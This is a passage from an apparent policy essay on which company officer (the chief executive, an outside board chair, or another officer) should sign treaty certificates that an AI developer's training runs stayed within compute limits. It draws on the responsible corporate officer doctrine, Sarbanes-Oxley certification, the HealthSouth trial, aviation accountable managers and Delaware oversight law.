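The developer can cancel a single training job without stopping its other work. A provider that doesn't know which job belongs to which model can only cut off chips in bulk, which might also shut down a service that millions of people use. Ending the contract takes longer. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations,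 three times the limit on the sample certificate.

A provider may also have its own commercial interests in intervening. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, have invested in it and buy its products. Forlini quotes warnings in the prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about Anthropic's compute requirements that help them compete. A treaty law that let providers cut off a customer on suspicion would give them an excuse to do so for commercial reasons. A safer rule would have the provider report its suspicion to the national authority, which could then order the cutoff.

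If a developer does the first stage of training on Google's chips and the reinforcement learning on Amazon's, each supplier has records of only part of the model's compute. Only the developer can add up the total, so a supplier's officer cannot sign in place of the developer's. Each supplier could still certify how many chips it supplied and for how long, which would give the authority an independent check on the developer's list of clusters.

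Even when a developer sets up its own data centers, other companies may run them. Anthropic plans to set up data centers under the name Anthropic Direct, but Forlini reports that outside partners will find the sites and power, manage the buildings and lease the compute to Anthropic. OpenAI designed and led a $30 billion site in Georgia, its first, according to Constantin, while TechRadar cites reports that it was reviving plans to lease whole facilities. An officer's statement about "our clusters" could therefore cover buildings where the company has no employees.

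### Punishing those who could have prevented it

The signer should be an officer who can withhold the chips or stop the job, because the penalty is meant to prevent illegal runs and can do so only if the person who fears it is able to act on that fear. At the developers described above, several people have part of this power and only the chief executive clearly has all of it, so this argument rules out some candidates without settling on one.

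American food and drug law goes further and can punish an officer who had the power to prevent a violation but did not know about it. This rule, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, began with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some were mislabeled or below standard. The jury could not agree on whether the company was guilty, but it convicted Dotterweich, though there was no evidence that he was personally involved in the shipments.

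The Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that Congress had chosen to place the risk on people who could find out about the danger and prevent it, rather than on customers, who could not protect themselves. Anyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal shipment could be guilty. The majority declined to list which employees that covered and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that officers should not be punished for what others did unless Congress clearly says so.

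*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration found rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in a Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the agency wrote to Park about the conditions. Park consulted the company's lawyer, who said the Baltimore manager was dealing with it. Park did nothing more, and a later inspection again found signs of rodents. The jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

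The Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. It said prosecutors must show that the officer's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that they failed to do so. Officers have a duty to look for violations and to set up measures to prevent them. They can defend themselves by showing that they were "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation.

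The false statements law applies only to knowing lies. A treaty law could fill that gap by also making it an offense for a responsible officer to fail to prevent an illegal run. Ignorance would then no longer protect the officer, who would have good reason to ask for the logs. The law could also name the officer in advance, which would avoid the uncertainty that *Dotterweich* left about who is responsible.

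Congress would have to create this offense explicitly, because *Dotterweich* and *Park* interpret a food and drug statute, and courts usually presume that a serious crime requires a guilty state of mind. The Clean Water Act and Clean Air Act show one way to draft it. Both expressly include "any responsible corporate officer" among the people prosecutors can charge, though most crimes under these acts still require knowledge or negligence.

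### Is it fair to punish an officer who didn't know?

Critics of the doctrine object that it punishes people for their job titles. An officer can set up sensible controls, hire good staff, and still be convicted because a subordinate ignored the rules. In his *Park* dissent, Justice Stewart accepted that an officer could be guilty through carelessness, but thought the trial judge had let the jury convict Park merely for having been in charge.

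The objection was easier to dismiss when the penalty was $250. But in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company that caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Prosecutors had agreed that their investigation found no one at the company who knew at the time that the eggs were contaminated. The court answered that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for someone else's crime.

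Defenders reply that nobody has to become a senior officer. Those who accept the position gain authority over a dangerous activity, often with high pay, and the public has no comparable way to protect itself. The defense of powerlessness also protects the officers whom it would be least fair to hold liable. If the chief executive overruled a compute chief who had ordered a run stopped, the compute chief would have a strong claim to that defense, but the chief executive would not.

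How convincing this is for AI depends on how hard violations are to prevent. Park had to rely on others to keep many warehouses clean, and rodents can get in without anyone deciding to let them in. But a run near 10^26 operations needs thousands of chips for weeks, and someone has to assign them. An officer who requires personal approval for every job above a certain size could easily prevent the most obvious violations. That rule would not catch a team that reached the limit in many small stages, or resolve a disagreement over whether the operations used to generate data count toward the total. It seems harsh to imprison an officer for such an error if the officer's checks were reasonable.

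An AI law could respond to this by grading offenses, as food and drug law does. Under that law, a first violation without intent carries up to one year in prison, and a violation with intent to defraud carries up to three. An AI law could reserve its longest sentences for officers who knew of an illegal run or lied about it, and give lighter penalties, or only fines, to those who failed to prevent one. It could also let officers defend themselves by proving that they took reasonable care, which the American doctrine does not clearly allow.

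### The accountable manager in European aviation

European aviation rules require a company to give a named person enough power before anything goes wrong. Under EU Regulation 965/2012, every airline must appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that the airline can finance all its activities and carry them out as the rules require. Regulation 1321/2014 requires the same of companies that maintain aircraft, whose accountable managers also sign a statement that the company's manual meets the rules and that the company will always follow it.

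The reference to money is deliberate, because an airline that is short of cash may be tempted to postpone repairs, and a safety manager without a budget can do little except complain. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency says the accountable manager of a maintenance company will normally be the chief executive. If the company appoints someone else, the aviation authority needs assurance that this person has direct access to the chief executive and enough money for maintenance.

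The accountable manager needs a basic understanding of the regulation but not technical expertise. The company must also name the managers who supply that expertise and answer to the accountable manager. Under the European rules, the signer must personally have power but can rely on subordinates for technical knowledge. This works better for a promise to follow a manual than for a statement that no unlisted run took place, because that statement is false if a subordinate leaves a run out.

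Airlines break maintenance rules mostly by spending too little, so a manager with a sufficient budget can usually prevent the violation, whereas an AI developer breaks a limit on training by using too much compute. The developer's signer would need money for staff to check the logs, but also the power to refuse chips to a team that has the budget for them. A finance chief might be able to fund the staff but not refuse the chips.

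A national authority could adapt the aviation agency's test by asking any signer other than the chief executive for written proof of both. The proof might be a checking budget that other executives can't cut during the year, and a standing order requiring cluster administrators to cancel a job when the signer tells them to. The order would be easy to test by having the signer tell the administrators, without warning, to cancel a small job and timing how long they take to comply.

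## The chief executive as signer

Europe's aviation regulator expects the accountable manager to be the chief executive because that person has both the money and the authority. The same reasoning, applied to an AI developer, gives an argument with three premises:

1. The chief executive can overrule everyone else in the company about how it uses its chips.
2. A chief executive who risks prison for a false certificate will demand reliable information before signing.
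3. A chief executive with reliable information will stop violations and will not order any.

If all three are true, requiring the chief executive's signature makes violations less likely.

The premise about power is close to true at the developers described above, where the chief executive can have the final say in disputes over chips. The board can dismiss a chief executive but is unlikely to step in over a single run. However, a chief executive can only overrule decisions they hear about, and may not hold the real power, since a founder may give the title to a subordinate and go on giving the orders.

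The other premises are about how people behave when they face legal penalties. The best evidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which American chief executives have signed certifications for more than twenty years.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley makes executives sign

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires two separate certifications, under sections 302 and 906. The chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company sign both with each annual and quarterly report.

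Section 302, as it stands in the U.S. Code, covers both facts and process. The officers state that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no important untruth or misleading omission and presents the company's finances fairly. They also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have designed them so that important information reaches them. They must have evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers or staff with a significant role in the controls.

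Section 906 is shorter and carries the criminal penalties. It requires the officers to certify that the report fully complies with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's condition "in all material respects".

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Chief executive and finance chief | Chief executive and finance chief |
| Facts | Report is accurate and fair, as far as the officer knows | Report complies with the law and is fair |
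| Process | Officers designed and evaluated the controls and disclosed weaknesses | None |
| Enforcement | Civil cases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Criminal prosecution |
| Maximum for a knowing violation | No prison term in the section | 10 years and $1 million |
| Maximum for a willful violation | No prison term in the section | 20 years and $5 million |

Sarbanes-Oxley treats "willful" false certification as a more serious crime than "knowing" false certification. Salky and Rosman (2004), in *Is Sarbanes-Oxley Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge?*, explain that, in the government's reading, an officer commits the lesser crime by certifying a report they know is false. To prove the greater one, prosecutors must also show that the officer knew the law prohibited signing it. A warning printed above the signature line of an AI certificate would make that knowledge much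 easier to prove.

Lawyers disagree about how much fault section 302 requires. Zito (2020), in *SOX 302 Certifications*, thinks it implies strict liability, under which an officer can be liable without fault. Marc and A.B. Steinberg, in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarizing their research, say it covers negligent as well as intentional conduct. Under either reading, the SEC could pursue a chief executive who signed carelessly.

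Two smaller features of the system would matter for AI. The first is that a chief executive who knows a report is false can choose not to file it. Salky and Rosman note that the fine for late filing was only $100 a day. A developer would readily pay that to hide an illegal run, so a missing AI certificate would need a more serious consequence, such as an immediate inspection. The second is a provision next to section 302 in the U.S. Code. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay bonuses and profits on company shares from the 12 months after the false report. The text doesn't explicitly require the misconduct to be their own. An AI law could use a similar rule to put a chief executive's bonuses and share profits at risk even if they didn't know a certificate was false, without sending anyone to prison for an honest mistake.

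### How often a false signature leads to a case

A long maximum sentence deters signers only if they think conviction is possible. If a chief executive puts the chance of conviction at one in fifty, the expected penalty from even a 20-year sentence is less than five months.

*Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) examines the SEC's enforcement of section 302 since it took effect. From 2020 to 2024, the agency brought fewer than two dozen actions accusing chief executives or finance chiefs of violating its certification rule. In fiscal 2023, it filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds. Assuming, conservatively, that 3,000 companies filed four reports a year, chief executives signed about 60,000 certifications in those five years.

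The SEC has never brought a case solely over a careless certification, and it has apparently brought only one solely over a knowingly false certification. It usually adds the certification charge to a fraud case it would have brought anyway. Most of the accused run small companies, and enforcement against executives of the large companies in the S&P 500 is "nearly nonexistent". Zito's review of five years of SEC actions reached much the same conclusion. Enforcement has since become even rarer. InvestmentNews' *SEC corporate enforcement hits multi-decade low as agency refocuses on fraud* (2026) reports that the agency began only five actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in the first half of fiscal 2026.

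Steinberg and Steinberg reject the explanation that the count is low because the threat works and executives rarely sign false reports. They point out that even when the SEC does find false reports, it seldom treats the signature as an offense in itself. Their figures cover civil cases, not criminal prosecutions under section 906. Still, the figures seriously weaken the premise about prison, because an executive at a large company who looked at this record would see little reason to worry about an honest but careless signature.

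An AI authority would have a much easier job than the SEC, because it might receive only a few dozen certificates a year and could examine each one. But the signers would run some of the most valuable companies in the world, and the SEC has mostly left such companies alone.

### Whether certification changed anything

Researchers have looked for effects of certification in share prices and in the accounts themselves. The price studies use an SEC order from the summer of 2002, just before Sarbanes-Oxley, that required the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts. Most had to do so by August 14. If investors learned something from an executive's oath, the share price should have moved when the executive took it. The studies measure this movement with the abnormal return, which is a share's actual return minus the return expected from its usual relationship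 to the market.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies with the August deadline. They found no significant abnormal returns for companies whose executives certified or for those whose executives didn't, and called certification a "non-event". Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". Nearly all the companies that failed to certify were bankrupt or already known to have accounting trouble.

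Griffin (2003) disputed this result in a letter to the SEC enclosing a study written with David Lont. He objected that Bhattacharya and colleagues had included the certification days when they calculated normal price movement, which makes an unusual movement harder to detect. Griffin and Lont found that prices moved more than usual around certification, but they measured only the size of the moves, not the direction. Griffin took the larger moves as a sign that investors were unsure what the new rules would cost. A later study, *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), found that shares rose on average when executives certified.

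The most relevant of these studies for AI is about banks, because outsiders find it hard to judge what a bank's loans are worth. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) examined 40 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Their shares gained an average of 0.2% to 0.3% on the days their own executives certified, which could have been chance. But the whole group had also risen on July 31, when the first two banks certified, perhaps because investors then expected the others to follow. The combined gain over the two days was 0.85% to 1%, which is statistically significant. The next 25 largest banks, which were exempt from the order, had no significant gain.

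Hirtle also found that the gains were larger at banks with more loans that outsiders struggle to assess. Over the next five quarters, analysts' earnings forecasts for the certifying banks moved closer together relative to forecasts for the exempt banks. The result is only suggestive, because the main estimate depends on including July 31 and the exempt banks were much smaller. It does fit the idea that an executive's oath is most useful to outsiders who can see little for themselves, and a foreign government can see very little inside an AI developer. But investors in an American bank could count on American courts to punish a false oath, and a rival government might not be able to.

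Share prices reflect what investors believed, but treaty negotiators need to know whether certification makes companies behave better. Shette and Kuntluru (2025), in *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, tested this on 4,128 Indian companies, using a 2013 law that required executives to certify annual results but not quarterly ones. A company that earned 1.98 million rupees may be tempted to report 2.0 million. If many companies do this, too many reported profits have zero as their second digit and too few have nine. Annual profits showed this pattern to a statistically significant degree in the two years before the law, but not in the two years after it. Quarterly figures showed no such improvement.

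The contrast between annual and quarterly figures makes this the best evidence that a signature changes what companies report, but it is limited because rounding up is a minor form of manipulation and other parts of the same law also affected annual accounts. Mastrolia (2009), in *Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality?*, found that after sections 302 and 906 took effect in the United States, reporting improved at companies that had manipulated their earnings most and got worse at those that had done so least. The law might have restrained the worst offenders, or the pattern might be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme when measured again.

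### The trial of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under Sarbanes-Oxley. The company overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion between 1996 and 2002. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, according to PBS NewsHour's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. Five of them were former finance chiefs, who all testified against Scrushy. One of the five, William Owens, had also secretly recorded his conversations with Scrushy for the FBI.

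Scrushy's lawyers admitted the fraud but denied that he knew about it. They blamed "rats in the accounting department," who they said had also hidden it from the company's lawyers and auditors. They said the finance chiefs were lying for selfish reasons. According to American Medical News (2005), the lawyers claimed that the subordinates had inflated the share price to get rich, then turned on Scrushy to save themselves.

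Salky and Rosman describe the three charges that were under section 906. One was for willfully certifying a false report for the second quarter of 2002. By the third quarter someone else held the title of chief executive, and the second charge was for causing that person and the finance chief to certify another false report. The third was for attempting to cause the finance chief to certify an amended version. The judge dismissed two of the three during the trial, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Judge Drops More Charges Against Scrushy* (2005), and left one count of false certification for the jury. On June 28, 2005, after more than 20 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Scrushy of everything.

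Legal experts disagreed about what the verdict meant. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005), John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, said that a jury in a neutral city would have quickly convicted Scrushy, who was a well-known philanthropist in Birmingham. Other experts pointed out that jurors who didn't believe Scrushy took part in the fraud were unlikely to convict him on the certificate alone. Charna Sherman, a defense lawyer, called the verdict "a real blow" to what Congress had intended.

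Earlier that year a New York jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers, the former chief executive of WorldCom, who also claimed not to have known about a fraud. The main witness against Ebbers was one former finance chief, while the Birmingham jury did not convict even after hearing from five. A chief executive therefore can't be sure in advance that a plea of ignorance will work.

HealthSouth was less of a failure for certification than the acquittal suggests. Owens and another finance chief, Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to crimes that included violating the certification provisions. An account on a University of Wollongong website says that the new penalties helped drive Smith to go to the authorities, which exposed the full extent of the fraud. If so, the threat of prison worked, but on a finance chief rather than the chief executive. In 2009 an Alabama judge also found Scrushy liable to HealthSouth's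 shareholders for fraud and ordered him to pay them $2.88 billion, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009). A civil claim need only be more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

### A chief executive who denies knowing of a run

Suppose a developer's chief executive signs the sample certificate, and inspectors later find a reinforcement learning run of 3 × 10^25 operations missing from the list. The head of research and the chief compute officer plead guilty. Both testify that the chief executive approved the run in a conversation and told them to leave it out. The chief executive says the other two hid it to meet a deadline.

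This case resembles the HealthSouth prosecution, but with fewer witnesses. It is undisputed that the run took place and that the certificate was false, so the prosecution has to prove what the chief executive knew. Jurors may doubt the witnesses because they have plea bargains to protect, and the chip logs can't show what the chief executive knew because they record computing jobs, not conversations. Willful blindness would be no easier to prove. A jury could easily acquit on these facts.

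A law could require companies to create better evidence before anything goes wrong. For example, it could require the chief executive to approve every run above 10^25 operations in writing before it starts, and to receive a monthly list of the largest jobs on every cluster. If the run missing from the certificate appeared on one of those lists, the chief executive would have to explain the omission. If it appeared on none, the claim that subordinates hid it would be more believable, and an acquittal would more likely be the right result.

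A civil penalty would also help, as the 2009 judgment suggests. The authority could apply the civil standard of proof when fining a chief executive or banning them from running a developer, and reserve prison for cases with written evidence.

Scrushy's second and third charges illustrate another gap. If only the chief executive can commit the crime of false certification, a founder who wants an illegal run can become executive chairman and let a successor sign. So the law should also make it a crime to cause someone else to sign a false certificate.

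### Certifying facts and certifying a process

A penalty for knowingly false certifications gives a nervous signer a reason to ask for reassurance and avoid the details, because it doesn't apply to officers who never learn of a violation. Section 302 counters this by requiring officers to certify that they designed controls to bring them the facts.

The purest example of certifying a process is Rule 3130 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Every year a brokerage's chief executive certifies that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, test and modify policies reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. The chief executive also certifies that he or she has met the chief compliance officer at least once in the previous 12 months to discuss those processes.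 A written report describing the processes must go to the firm's board and audit committee.

According to FINRA's notes to the rule, the chief executive certifies only that the firm has the processes in place, not that it obeyed the law. FINRA can fine people or bar them from the industry but cannot imprison them.

The sample certificate could use either form:

| Subject | Certifying the fact | Certifying the process |
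|---|---|---|
| Runs | The list contains every run above 10^25 operations | Staff compared the list with the chip-hours of every cluster, and the signer reviewed what they could not explain |
| Models | No model exceeded 10^26 operations | Research staff traced each model back to its first run, and a separate team recalculated the total |
| Clusters | The company has declared every cluster | Finance staff checked the declaration against all leases and invoices and asked each team about borrowed chips |
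| Controls | The controls work | Testers tried to get an unlisted run past the controls in the last 90 days, and the signer discussed the results with them |

Each form catches cases that the other misses. Suppose nobody compared the list with the chip-hours, but the company happened to stay within the limits. The factual statement would be true and the process statement false, so the authority could act before any violation occurred. The case would also be simple to prove, because a chief executive knows whether a discussion with the testers took place.

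Suppose a chief executive secretly orders a run on a cluster the company has never declared. Staff may have honestly carried out all the checks on the records they had, so the process statements could be literally true and only the factual statements would be lies. A law that copied Rule 3130 alone would offer little help against the worst offender, so the chief executive should certify both the process and the facts.

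In a third case, a research team disguises a large run as many small jobs and gets it past sound controls. The factual statement is false, but the chief executive didn't know that, and the process statement is true. The chief executive has committed no crime under either form, which seems fair, and the prosecutor can pursue the team instead.

### Distance, routine and scapegoats

Critics of chief executive certification say that the signer is too far from the facts. A chief executive can't read thousands of job records a day, and may not know how to total a model's training compute. But chief executives of large companies don't check the ledgers behind their accounts either. The signature is meant to make the person who controls every budget fund the checks and ask what they found. This reply is weaker for AI, because accountants have shared rules and a long-established auditing profession,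 while methods for counting training compute are still unsettled. If two honest teams can get different totals for the same run, the chief executive needs a rule for choosing which total to certify.

Signing may also become a habit. Chief executives sign many documents, including the voluntary Joint Commitment, and the SEC's record gives them little reason to treat one more as dangerous. A compliance system may even protect them. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies that had to obey all of Sarbanes-Oxley with companies that had a temporary exemption from a key provision. After the act, exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executive when they announced a correction to their earnings, while companies under the full rules became 26% less likely. Apparently, following all the rules made the chief executive look less to blame. The comparison concerns the whole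 package of rules, not the signature alone, but it suggests that certification may not automatically increase accountability.

Signing should be less likely to become routine in AI, because there are fewer things to certify. In the earlier example, a run of 10^25 operations took 0.8% of the yearly capacity of 100,000 chips, so a developer with that many chips could complete at most about 125 such runs a year. A chief executive could read the whole list in an hour. An authority could then call the chief executive in and ask what a few of the runs were for, without lawyers having prepared the answers.

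The remaining fear is that someone lower down will take the blame, as happened at HealthSouth, where the finance chiefs were convicted and the founder went free. Chief executives also protect themselves with sub-certifications, which show whom to accuse if a figure turns out to be wrong. Making one of those subordinates the official signer would hardly help them, since that person would then be legally responsible for the certificate. If the chief executive signs, prosecutors at least have a reason to ask what the subordinates told their boss. Subordinates would be safer if the law let them attach a written objection to the certificate and required the company to file the two together. A chief executive who signed a certificate with such an objection attached could not later claim that nobody had mentioned the run.

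## The board chair as signer

A written objection achieves little if it reaches only the chief executive who ordered the training run. The directors are the only people in a company who outrank the chief executive. The chair schedules and leads the board's meetings and has much influence over what the directors discuss. In most companies, a chair acting alone can't dismiss anyone or cancel a run.

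An independent chair is not an employee and has no tie to the company that is likely to affect their judgment. Some companies instead give the post to the chief executive or another manager. If the chief executive is also the chair, the chair's signature adds nothing to the chief executive's. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* allow this arrangement but require the independent directors to appoint one of themselves each year as lead independent director, who can do part of an independent chair's job.

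### Who chairs the developers in late 2026

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group, the company the Foundation controls. Bret Taylor chairs both, according to the Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Taylor as an independent director and says the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University, has chaired Alphabet, Google's parent company, since 2018. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) classifies him as independent. It argues that separating the chair's role from that of the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, clarifies their responsibilities and improves accountability.

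The other two chairs are managers. Daniela Amodei is president and chairperson of Anthropic, and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) names Mark Zuckerberg as chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder. The other eleven nominees to Meta's board in 2026 were all independent, and Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy Treasury secretary, was the lead independent director.

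| Developer | Chair | Chair's job in management | Possible outside signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bret Taylor | None | The chair |
| Alphabet | John Hennessy | None | The chair |
| Anthropic | Daniela Amodei | President | A director elected by the trust that chooses most of the board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive | Robert Kimmitt, lead independent director |

A director who is independent of management can still have an interest in more capable AI. Taylor co-founded Sierra, a start-up that has built its products partly on OpenAI's models. Several of Meta's independent directors run companies that buy its advertising, and Meta's board decided that these purchases do not interfere with the directors' judgment. A treaty law could set a stricter test that excludes directors whose businesses depend on the developer's next model.

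### What an outside chair would add

An outside chair usually has less to gain from a forbidden run than a chief executive does. If a run would raise the developer's share price by 10%, a chief executive with $5 billion in shares would gain $500 million, while a chair with $5 million would gain $500,000. If both faced the same prison term for signing a false certificate, the chair would have far less reason to risk it. An outside chair also has no boss in the company who can demand a signature, and can usually resign without losing a main source of income.

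The chair's power comes from the board's ability to dismiss the chief executive, which depends in practice on who can dismiss the directors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of the company's shareholder votes and could replace directors who opposed him. At OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, so no other shareholder could replace them.

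Anthropic's position is less clear. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of the seven board seats, but one of the four was vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. Read literally, the rule would let him decide a tied vote on his own dismissal. Under Anthropic's planned share sale, the founders would also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. They and the employees together could overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi).

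### Distance from the facts

Directors get most of their information about the company from its managers. Meta says its board oversees risk based on regular reports from management and internal auditors, with outside advice where appropriate. The boards of Meta and Alphabet each met eight times in 2025, or about once every 46 days, so a large run could cross the sample certificate's limit between two meetings.

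Directors can investigate further. Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, which has access to all the company's books, records, facilities and employees. A separate audit committee oversees risks to Alphabet's infrastructure, including its capacity. Hennessy, Alphabet's chair, sits on neither committee, so even at a company with an independent chair, another director may be better placed to sign.

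The signature could also compromise the chair's main job. Suppose a chair signs in January and in March hears a rumor of an unlisted run. A thorough investigation might prove that the chair had signed a false certificate. Delaware courts already recognize this conflict. They don't trust directors who face a substantial likelihood of personal liability to decide impartially whether their company should sue over the same events. A treaty law could reduce the conflict by protecting signers who promptly correct a certificate after learning it was wrong, but the chair would still have a reputation to defend.

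### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2022 and 2023

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2024 she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the company had not told the board in advance and that directors learned of the release on Twitter. She repeated this account at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that Toner saw screenshots of ChatGPT on Twitter and was unsurprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed".

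Other former directors gave similar evidence. Shivon Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Tasha McCauley worried that chief executive Sam Altman was not forthcoming enough for the board's unusual structure to work.

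None of the three witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their seats after trying to remove Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. The judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the case was about OpenAI's mission and money, so the outcome doesn't settle what the directors knew.

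Taylor and Larry Summers, then also a director, replied for OpenAI in The Economist in 2024 that ChatGPT began as a research project using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They did not dispute that the board wasn't told about the release beforehand. Their point about the release's importance is fair. A board might reasonably leave such a release to managers, and no law required OpenAI to tell the directors.

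Toner's complaint about safety processes is closer to what a treaty signer would face. She said on the podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so it was basically impossible for the board to know how well they worked. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, gives an example. Altman told the board that a joint safety panel of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Directors also learned from an employee, who stopped one of them in a hallway, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval.

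Taylor responded to the podcast by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the board did not fire Altman in November 2023 over concerns about product safety or security. This finding addresses the board's motives but leaves open whether the board's information was accurate.

The GPT-4 episode suggests that an outside director can check a claim about controls by asking for the paperwork. Hidden training runs are harder to check, because a director can't ask for the records of a run they have never heard of. OpenAI's chair during these events was Greg Brockman, who was also its president and almost certainly knew about ChatGPT before its release. If a treaty had required the chair to sign, the signer would have been the best-informed director but also the least independent.

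The dismissal of Altman also began with an insider. According to Robertson and Lopatto, Toner testified that it started when Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a fellow director, approached her with serious concerns about Altman. The board said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back. Directors who could point to an illegal training run would have a stronger case to put to the staff, but they might still struggle to remove a popular chief executive.

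### What directors already owe under Delaware law

Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts don't expect directors to know about everything a company does. The leading case, from 1996, involved Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented the payments. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that required the directors to pay nothing, and wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for reporting information to it. Directors are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system, or, as Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006, for setting one up and then consciously ignoring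 what it shows.

This is a low standard, and for years courts dismissed most such claims early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a claim can survive. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received alarming test results, but the minutes contained no evidence that the directors heard about them. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed. The company's routine compliance with food regulations was no defense, because the board itself had no system for monitoring the company's most important risk. The parties later settled for $60 million.

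If a treaty made it a crime to exceed a limit on training, a court could easily regard compliance as equally central to a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. The argument is weaker for Alphabet, which has many other businesses. A court applying *Marchand* would look for a board committee on compliance, a regular schedule for discussing it and minutes of those discussions, rather than ask whether the chair knew how many operations were used to train each model. A director could therefore fully meet this duty of oversight without knowing about a training run that managers had hidden.

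Caremark claims are civil cases, and any money recovered normally goes to the company. A treaty law that imprisoned a chair for failing to discover a run would go much further, and part-time directors might refuse to serve. They would more readily accept a penalty for lying about their own oversight.

### Board resolutions in health care

Some directors of American health-care companies already sign statements about their oversight. When the government accuses a company of defrauding Medicare or another public health program, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services can seek to bar it from those programs. Many companies avoid this by accepting a corporate integrity agreement, which usually lasts five years. The agreement imposes checks on the company and often requires its managers to sign certifications.

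The board, or a committee that includes independent directors, typically meets at least quarterly to review the compliance program and the compliance officer's performance. Each year it usually gives the inspector general a description of the documents it reviewed and any other steps it took, such as hiring an outside adviser. Some agreements require it to hire an independent expert to assess the program.

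The board then adopts a resolution that every member signs. It states that they made a reasonable inquiry and concluded that, to the best of their knowledge, the company has an effective compliance program. If they can't reach that conclusion, they must explain why and describe what they are doing to fix the problem. This option lets a director with doubts report them to the government without accusing anyone of a crime or resigning.

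Such a resolution doesn't guarantee good conduct. Pfizer's 2009 integrity agreement required one from its audit committee. In 2018 the company paid nearly $24 million to settle claims that it had used a charity to cover Medicare patients' share of the cost of its drugs. It accepted another integrity agreement but didn't admit liability. One company's history can't show whether the resolutions made violations rarer, but it suggests that a company can get into trouble again even when its directors follow the procedure.

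### A statement a chair could sign

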